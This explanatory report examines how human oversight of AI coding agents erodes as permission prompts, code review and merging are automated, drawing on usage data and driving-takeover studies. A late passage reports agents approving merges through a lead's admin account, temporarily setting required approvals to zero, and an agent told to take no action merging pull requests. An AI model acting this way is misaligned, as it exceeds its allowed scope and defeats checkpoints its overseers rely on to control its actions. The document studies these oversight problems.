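# How human oversight of AI agents erodes as approval steps are automated

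## What does it take for a person to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent here means a language model that uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account to carry out a task over many steps. Human oversight means that at least one person supervises the agent, usually with the authority to stop it or undo its effects. The first programmers who used language models relayed every step themselves, copying code out of a chat window, running it, and copying the error message back. Developers have since automated those steps one at a time, and each automated step removed a chance for somebody to notice a mistake.

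Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act mandates effective human oversight as a main way of reducing risk. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

### One coding task, from request to deployment

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a small session in its documentation. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in auth.ts behaves as it should. The agent runs them with the command `npm test` and gets three failures. It opens auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports this in one line.

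Each of those actions is a tool call. The model outputs a request to run a command or open a file, and the surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. This session has five tool calls. A larger task, such as restructuring the whole login module, can produce dozens.

In a working company, the change goes through more steps. A developer can read the diff, which lists the changed lines. Somebody merges the change into the team's shared code, and a release process deploys it to the servers that customers use.

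Suppose the tests in the example failed because a faulty expiry check rejected valid login tokens (the digital passes a site issues when a user logs in), and the agent fixed this by deleting the check. No test covers an expired token, so all three tests pass and the closing message is accurate, but anyone with an old stolen token can now log in. A person could stop this change at several points.

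| Place | What the person can examine | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Each piece of code and each error message, in transit | Nothing runs |
| Plan approval | A description of the intended changes | The agent makes no edits |
| Permission prompt | One tool call, just before it runs | The agent waits |
| Watching the session | Tool calls and results as they appear | The agent carries on |
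| Diff review | All the changed lines, after the edit | Depends on whether merging requires a review |
| Merge | The change as a candidate for the shared code | The change stays out, unless merging is automatic |
| Deployment | The release as a whole | Nothing ships, unless releases are automatic |

The number of these places depends on the settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The login task therefore produces three permission prompts, one for each of the two test runs and one for the edit. If the developer saves an allow-rule for `npm test`, only the edit produces a prompt. If the developer instead switches to the mode that accepts edits automatically, only the test runs produce prompts. With both settings, the task produces no prompts.

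Refusing an action stops that action but not the task. Anthropic explains that the model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Approving a plan can also decide, with the same keystroke, who checks the work that follows. The approval menu that Anthropic documents offers one "yes" that lets the agent continue with a second model reviewing its actions, and another "yes" after which the developer reviews each edit. In the login task, the plan might read "correct the expiry check in auth.ts", and a developer who approved it would have no warning of a deletion.

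### Required, watching, or reading afterwards

A permission prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, so a distracted or absent person only delays the work. Someone who watches a running session and can interrupt it has less control, because the agent continues unless they step in. They have to notice the problem, decide what to do, and act before the harm occurs. How quickly they can stop the agent also depends on the controls. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the Escape key cancels the running tool call at once, whereas a typed correction waits until the current calls finish.

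A person who reads only the result of an agent's actions is too late to prevent them, but may be able to reverse them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before an edit, so a developer can restore the old version. Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

The same person can hold two of these positions at once. A developer who reads the diff after the agent finishes is too late to prevent the edit, but if merging requires their approval, they can still keep the deletion of the expiry check from reaching customers. If the agent has permission to merge without that approval, an equally careful review protects no one until the developer undoes the change.

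### Four conditions for effective oversight

A place to stand is not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to mitigate risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. (Their definitions use "agent" for the human being; "person" replaces it here.)

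The person needs causal power, "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. In the login task, a "reject" button on a change that the release process has already shipped would be a pseudo-option. Refusing a deletion at the permission prompt is a real option, but a narrow one if the agent can then make the same deletion with a different command.

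Epistemic access means that the person overseeing the system has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They don't need perfect knowledge, but they must understand what the system is doing, what the risks are, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. A developer who sees four deleted lines at the prompt needs to know that those lines enforced the expiry date. Even a command that looks harmless, such as `npm test`, requires some knowledge, because it runs whatever script the project's configuration file names, and an agent with permission to edit files may have edited that configuration file.

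Self-control means that the person "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then follow through. This requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and they count that oversight as ineffective. On their account, a worker who hits a stop button by reflex still exercises self-control, so acting quickly is not in itself a problem. A developer who has approved forty harmless prompts since lunch and presses the key before reading the next is at risk of losing self-control, even if they know what an expiry check is for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) ties this condition to job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

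The last condition is that overseers have "intentions that are fitting for their role". They have to want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Malice would violate this condition, but in an office, role conflict is more likely to. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both police an AI system for unfairness and invite only the best-looking candidates. Users of agents face a similar conflict by default because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, they pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. The developer who wants the login bug closed by five o'clock is also responsible for catching a bad fix. Accountability can help or hurt. If rejecting a change requires a written justification and approving it takes one click, a reviewer with mild doubts has a reason to approve it.

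On this account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A developer who had no way of learning what the deleted lines did is therefore not morally responsible for preventing the break-in, even if their name is on the approval. The paper cautions that legal responsibility is a separate matter.

Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, since what is sufficient for a factory robot differs from what is sufficient for an admissions tool, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Because the conditions are this flexible, they don't provide a measurement. They help to diagnose why a checkpoint failed, but finding out how often it fails requires counting the failures.

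### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Three quantities describe a checkpoint. The base rate is the share of incoming items that are harmful. The approval rate is the share of all items that the reviewer lets through. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 permission requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 5 and approves the other 995, for an approval rate of 99.5% and a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a catch rate of zero, but an approval rate of 100%, only half a percentage point higher than the perfect reviewer's. A reviewer who refuses 5 requests at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer and an expected catch rate of 0.5%.

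In general, write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. The approval rate is then

*a* = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

An observer who knows only *a* has one equation with three unknowns. If the base rate is also known, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. A reviewer cannot catch more harmful requests than they refuse in total, so *c* can be at most (1 − *a*)/*b*. With 5 harmful requests in 1,000 and an approval rate of 99.9%, the reviewer refused one request, so the catch rate is at most 20%. The approval rate does not set a minimum, however. A reviewer who approves 93% has refused 70 requests, which may include all five harmful ones or none. The catch rate is not enough on its own, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but also blocks all the harmless requests.

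A rubber stamp is a checkpoint whose reviewer approves almost everything and catches few of the harmful requests. The second part is harder to establish, because in ordinary use nobody knows how many requests are harmful. Finding out would require correctly sorting the harmful requests from the harmless ones, which is what the checkpoint was supposed to do. Experimenters can get around this by planting harmful requests and counting how many the reviewers stop.

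### What automation leaves to the person

People have long argued that the overseer's position gets worse as automation gets better. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about process plants and flight decks, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". The remaining tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

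Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they can build it only through practice with feedback. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly does not have that time.

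In software development, fixing easy bugs used to teach a developer how the login code worked. Now that the agent fixes those bugs, the developer sees the code for the first time in months when they have to approve or reject a subtle change at a permission prompt.

Monitoring is difficult even when the operator stays attentive. The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When a computer makes decisions faster and on more dimensions than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether those decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She recommended that operators practice for rare takeovers, on simulators if necessary. She also found it ironic that the most successful systems, which almost never need human intervention, may need the largest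 investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on control rooms and a handful of studies, and it has held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same ironies remained. It is less clear whether the argument fully applies to AI agents. Bainbridge allowed that where shutdown is simple and cheap, the straightforward answer is to shut down automatically. A coding agent working on a copy of the files fits that description, since a developer can stop it without crashing anything and review the diff later. An agent halfway through changing a live customer database looks much more like an aircraft in flight, which can't simply be stopped.

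Oversight also depends on which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In the login task under Manual mode, the agent gathers the test results and the files, diagnoses the fault and selects the fix. The developer can veto the fix just before it is implemented, but bases that decision on information the agent collected and a diagnosis the agent made.

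Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents instead by the role left to the user. For the login task the five roles would look like this:

- An operator plans the fix, and the agent suggests code on request.
- A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and asks for changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
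- An approver responds only when the agent needs a password, gets stuck, or reaches an action that requires a signature.
- An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

On this view, more involvement is not always better, because a user who intervenes in material too complex for them to follow may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep users in the approver role engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". An approver who has stopped reading has no more influence on the login code than an observer, even if the product was designed to give them more.

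Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can switch the same model between several levels of autonomy by pressing Shift+Tab. Anthropic chooses the default, and current versions start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a second model, rather than the developer, reviews most actions.

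## Which human steps have been removed from agent pipelines, and who removed them?

In about four years, software developers went from copying every line of code between a chatbot and their own computer to running agents that write, test, review and sometimes merge code without them. Users removed most of the early steps by changing settings. In 2026 vendors began to change the defaults, which also affects people who never change their settings.

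| Human step | What the person used to see | What took its place | Who made the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasting code from a chat window | Every piece of code and every error message | Agents that edit files and run commands | Vendors built them, users adopted them |
| Accepting each edit | The changed lines, before the agent wrote them to disk | A mode that accepts edits automatically | Users |
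| Approving each command | The text of the command, before it ran | "Don't ask again" and allow-rules | Users |
| Answering the remaining prompts | Whatever the rules did not cover | Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's Full Access mode | Users |
| Judging risky actions | The request and its context | Codex Auto-review (April 2026), Claude Code's auto mode (default from August 2026) | Users and administrators, then Anthropic |
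| Reviewing finished code | The diff | Reviews by a model, which on GitHub can count as approvals since September 2026 | Repository and company administrators |
| Merging | The change as a candidate for the shared code | Merges by the submitter, a script or an agent | Teams, and sometimes their agents |

### From pasting to approving

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers who used it relayed everything by hand. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, puts chat and autocomplete at level 0 of a six-level scale. At level 1 the agent edits files and runs commands, but asks before doing anything consequential. In July 2026 Osmani still considered level 1 the default for most people. At level 5 a managing agent assigns work to other agents, and people handle only the exceptions.

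Claude Code started at level 1. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, as Manual mode still does.

The developer still saw each change and command before it was carried out, but the agent now read the output, including error messages, itself. The developer could watch the terminal or do something else until the next prompt. Users who then turned on automatic acceptance of edits no longer saw the changed lines in advance, though they could still read the diff afterwards.

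### The rules users wrote for themselves

Frequent prompts cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts altogether by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but then they had to configure each new capability. They could also start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off every prompt. Allow-rules and the "don't ask again" button turn off prompts for only one class of command at a time.

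By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the shell in which the agent runs its commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

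How much these rules allow depends on the command they name. A rule for `npm test` covers one command, but a rule for `python` covers any program the agent writes in Python, including one that deletes or uploads files. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. If those are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything; if they are percentages of users who wrote rules, about half did. Many users who thought they were approving one tool had in effect turned off approval prompts for commands.

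The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks, because one click on "don't ask again" for a harmless command is enough to be counted. The 25% is a better measure of what people saw, although it counts sessions and so gives heavy users more weight. Anthropic published all these numbers when it announced a new default that it wanted users to accept, but they are still the most direct evidence available of how far users had removed the prompts themselves before any vendor did it for them.

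### Do experienced users stop watching?

A user who turns off prompts may still be following the session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) investigated this using usage data. The company used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze millions of interactions. Its researchers could not read the underlying sessions, so Claude made the judgments that required reading them, such as why a user had interrupted. To see the effect of experience, the researchers took all interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and sorted it by how many sessions each person had already had.

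Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the result less favorably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene "much more often".

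Interrupts did rise, but part of the rise would appear even if people were paying no more attention than before. A new user who dislikes a command refuses it at the prompt, while an experienced user with prompts off has to interrupt, so the same objection is counted as an interrupt instead of a refusal. The study charts interrupts by experience but not refused prompts, so it does not show whether experienced users object more or less often overall.

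Users also interrupt for fairly mundane reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and found Claude slow, hanging or excessive in 17%. Others had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the requirements (5%). No listed category is about danger, though some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful.

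There is also a selection problem. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five sessions a day, and such unusually heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default pushed beginners toward approving. More experience with the tool also does not always go with more intervention. Among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

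Independent data suggest that much of the checking happens after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. More often they let the turn finish and then sent a correction, even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the user relies on the agent for all the code. A correction shows that the user looked at the result, or at least noticed that something didn't work, but it comes too late to prevent what the agent has already done.

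*SWE-chat* also offers evidence on how much an agent can make up for missing approval prompts by asking questions itself. Anthropic had found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

Some users probably watch a running session closely, while others start it and leave. The 9% rate can't distinguish the two groups, because in the other 91% of turns an attentive user with no objection leaves the same record as an absent one. Long turns make it more tempting to leave. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

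Anthropic found a similar pattern outside Claude Code, on its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. It estimated that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement in transcripts where nobody was steering the agent. People are thus least involved in the tasks with the most steps, where approving every step takes the most time.

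### Vendors put a model in the user's place

OpenAI was early to offer an alternative to approving each request by hand or skipping approval entirely. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network, and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers those requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. The user turns on Auto-review with a setting, which has no effect if they have told Codex never to ask for approval.

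In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as an opt-in preview for Team customers. In this mode, a second model allows or blocks the agent's actions. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt suggesting the switch. Auto mode remained opt-in at first for enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans, extending the change beyond programmers.

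Anthropic justified the new default with evidence that people had become poor at reviewing approval prompts and that the model did better. Users now see no request for most actions. Claude may ask the user after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

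The change added a check for some users. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so a command that a `python` rule would have approved automatically now goes to the model reviewer. Users who used to start sessions with prompts off and who accept the new default also gain a reviewer. The users who lost a human checkpoint were those who had kept the old default, including any who were still reading the prompts.

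Administrators sometimes made the decision for a whole company. Garner Health, a healthcare technology firm, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, replacing lists of approved commands that its platform team had maintained by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had built an automated reviewer before Anthropic released one. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved about 90% automatically, and forwarded anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The engineers hated the approval prompts, but the security and legal side considered skipping them too dangerous.

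The vendor selected these success stories, but they also show where people have brought back manual approval. The Nuro engineer returns to approving by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Garner's platform manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a payroll and software company, checks each tool call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure because, as he told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens". Administrators can also disable auto mode for everyone.

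### Models review the code, and can approve it

After prompts, which concern single actions, the next checkpoint is the pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. Teams traditionally require a second developer to approve it. They first added models to this step as extra reviewers, which does not by itself reduce the human reviewer's role. OpenAI says that a model automatically reviews every pull request inside the company, and that many engineers also run a model review before submitting one.

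GitHub, where most public code review happens, went from letting its AI assistant, Copilot, comment on code automatically to letting it approve code in about a year. In September 2025, GitHub announced that a repository could have automatic Copilot reviews without adopting any rules about who must approve a merge (*Copilot code review*, 2025). In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended those reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A few days later, GitHub gave Copilot the ability to approve pull requests, and its approval can count toward the number a repository requires before merging (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on.

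GitHub has kept one rule that preserves human review. When a developer asks Copilot's agent to write a change in a repository that requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve the change, so the person who requested it is not the only one to check it.

Models have already taken over some of the code review in public repositories. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents, merged or not, in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests. Agents alone reviewed about 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%.

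In repositories that had pull requests by both agents and humans, people took part in the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 30.1% for agents' and 30.8% for humans'. The kind of participation differed. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 1.6% on code by humans. Among pull requests that got a review, people did the reviewing without any agent in 25% of those by humans and 8% of those by agents. Duma and colleagues caution that a maintainer can read a change without commenting, so a missing review in the record doesn't prove that nobody looked.

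### How much agent code merges without a human reviewer?

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of agent activity on public GitHub, reports that 44.3% of the 230 pull requests by agents in its sample had no human reviewer. All were merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least 10 stars. With 230 cases, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way even if the sample were random.

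A later edition, Amplifying's *Autonomy*, puts the share at 54.5% of 268 pull requests from July 16 to August 14. The index added agents between editions, and the rates for individual agents moved in both directions, so the change in the overall share is not clear evidence of a rapid decline in human review. Review of pull requests by the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, fell from 87.5% to 70.7%, while review of Claude Code's rose from 33.3% to 44.4%.

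The definition of a human reviewer matters more than the sampling error. Amplifying counts a reviewer only if they are neither a bot nor the pull request's author. Copilot's agent opens pull requests from a bot account, so the developer who requested the work can count as the reviewer. Claude Code often works through the developer's own account, which makes the developer the author, so their review doesn't count even if they read every line of the diff. This difference may explain part of the gap between Copilot (78.3% with a human reviewer in the first sample) and Claude Code (33.3%).

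Larger studies disagree about the trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) retrieved the full pull request histories of repositories that use agents for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones. If that holds generally, developers at first merged agents' work unchecked and then returned to their usual review habits.

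In the same study, however, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests examined only by their author. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a reason to distrust any single trend line, including their own.

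Other data also suggest that one person usually handles an agent's pull request alone, and that the second person is disappearing from the process faster than the first. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer reviewed, fixed and merged the code in 78.9% of them. Small teams that ran many agents did not add reviewers to keep up. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

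Organizations that build AI have more formal review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analyzed public repositories from 224 such organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally.

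The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, each submitting at least 300 in at least one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests, down from around half in early 2024. Most of the projects kept formal review, but Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers were writing far fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted had nearly tripled.

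### When the reviewer on record is an agent

The companies that make the agents have gone further than most in removing human review. According to *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it merges over 30,000 changes a day and that its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. It also moved its automated tests to after the merge, though still before deployment. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said that people had still been reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. These statements describe people who remain responsible for code they mostly don't read, but none of them is a company policy ending human code review.

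Merge records can completely hide the removal of a human step. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 29,585 agent pull requests and found that automated accounts authorized only 54 merges, 0.24% of all merges, so judging by the accounts, humans authorized nearly all of them. A person had already reviewed the change in 33 of the 54, and the other 21 had no recorded review.

But an agent can use a person's account. Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that analyzes credit documents, was running many Claude Code sessions in parallel through one GitHub login. The company was preparing for a security audit, so it required someone other than the author to approve each change. From October 3 to 16, 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch (not counting a dependency bot's) met that requirement. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted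 through Manji's account.

Manji had made some of those decisions personally, left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which. The remaining 192 merges were approved from two engineers' accounts, but one of the engineers explained that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them.

In this case agents also removed the checkpoint. Manji's account had administrator rights, so any session that used it could change the rules it worked under. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the old number ten seconds later. During a security cleanup over the following days, other scripts repeatedly lifted the approval rule for individual merges, under an emergency exception that the team had recorded. Every change to the protection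 settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. In August, before the rule was in force, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests, which the team discovered only through a routine query.

Manji plans to give the agents their own identities and count only approvals from people, but three days after the study ended, the agents were still using the lead's account.

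## How long does a person need to take back control?

A developer who turns off permission prompts and watches the agent has to notice a mistake and stop the agent while it works. Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, and researchers have timed them in well over a hundred experiments. On average, the drivers intervened in under three seconds. Some took far longer, and even the quick ones needed several more seconds to drive steadily.

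### The driving experiment

To measure how long a driver needs to take back control, researchers put a participant in a driving simulator while the automation steers and brakes. The participant may be watching the road, reading, or typing on a phone. Timing starts when a hazard appears, such as a crashed car in the lane, or when the car gives an alert. It stops when the participant brakes, steers, or presses a button to take over. Many researchers count only a steering movement of at least 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed at least 10% of the way, so resting a hand on the wheel does not count.

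The takeover time is the measured time a participant takes to resume control. The time budget is how long the participant has before the car hits an obstacle or the automation reaches some other limit, such as the end of the lane markings.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) breaks a driver's response to a take-over alert into stages. Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when the car sounds an alert. They have to notice the sound, look up, and understand that the car ahead has stopped and that there is traffic in the next lane. They decide to brake instead of swerving. Then they put down the phone, move their hands and feet into position and press the pedal. Some stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel before knowing what is wrong. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, moving the arms back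 to the wheel took longer than perceiving the alert and working out what it meant.

### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Across many different conditions, the 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. At the top, the alert was a countdown that gave participants a minute to take over.

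To see what makes drivers take back control faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which holds most other factors constant.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
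| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Alert with sound instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a device delays takeover much more than the distraction itself does, presumably because the driver has to put the device down. The size of this effect is less certain than the table suggests. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 520 means, holding a device raised the takeover time in a typical urgent case from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, less than half the increase in the table.

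Drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget, because they use the extra time to check the mirrors, adjust their seat and assess the situation before they act. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore depends partly on how much time the experimenters gave people.

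The mean takeover time is probably also shorter than it would be on an ordinary trip. Participants sometimes did not react at all, and the experimenters left them out of the mean. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just practiced, unlike a driver whose car has handled the motorway alone for months.

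However, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, so people have less reason to hurry. Data from real cars are scarcer and suggest shorter times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The mean time was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer.

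### How many drivers miss the deadline?

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and an average takeover time hides them. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. According to Claims Journal (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, even though a request arrived every 30 to 45 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says the challenge for designers is "accommodating the full range of response times" rather than the mean or median.

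Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the mean takeover time was longer. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A distraction that adds a second to the average takeover time therefore tends to add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

An example of how much this matters requires the spread between individual drivers in one condition. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report can't be used here, because it describes the spread of 520 means, each of which has already averaged out its fast and slow drivers. Liang and colleagues list suitable figures from two experiments. In a 2016 study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers having a phone conversation in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of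 1.24 seconds. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so it is reasonable to assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. For a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the bell curve has

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2,

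and the share of drivers who miss a deadline of *d* seconds is

1 − Φ((ln *d* − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the young drivers, σ is 0.33 and μ is 1.24. With a deadline of 7 seconds, the value inside Φ is 2.13, and about 1.7% of drivers miss the deadline, or 1 in 60.

| Drivers | Mean (standard deviation) | Miss 5 s | Miss 7 s | Miss 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
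| Young, phone conversation, heavy traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) | 13% | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 s (1.84) | 29% | 8.3% | 1.2% |

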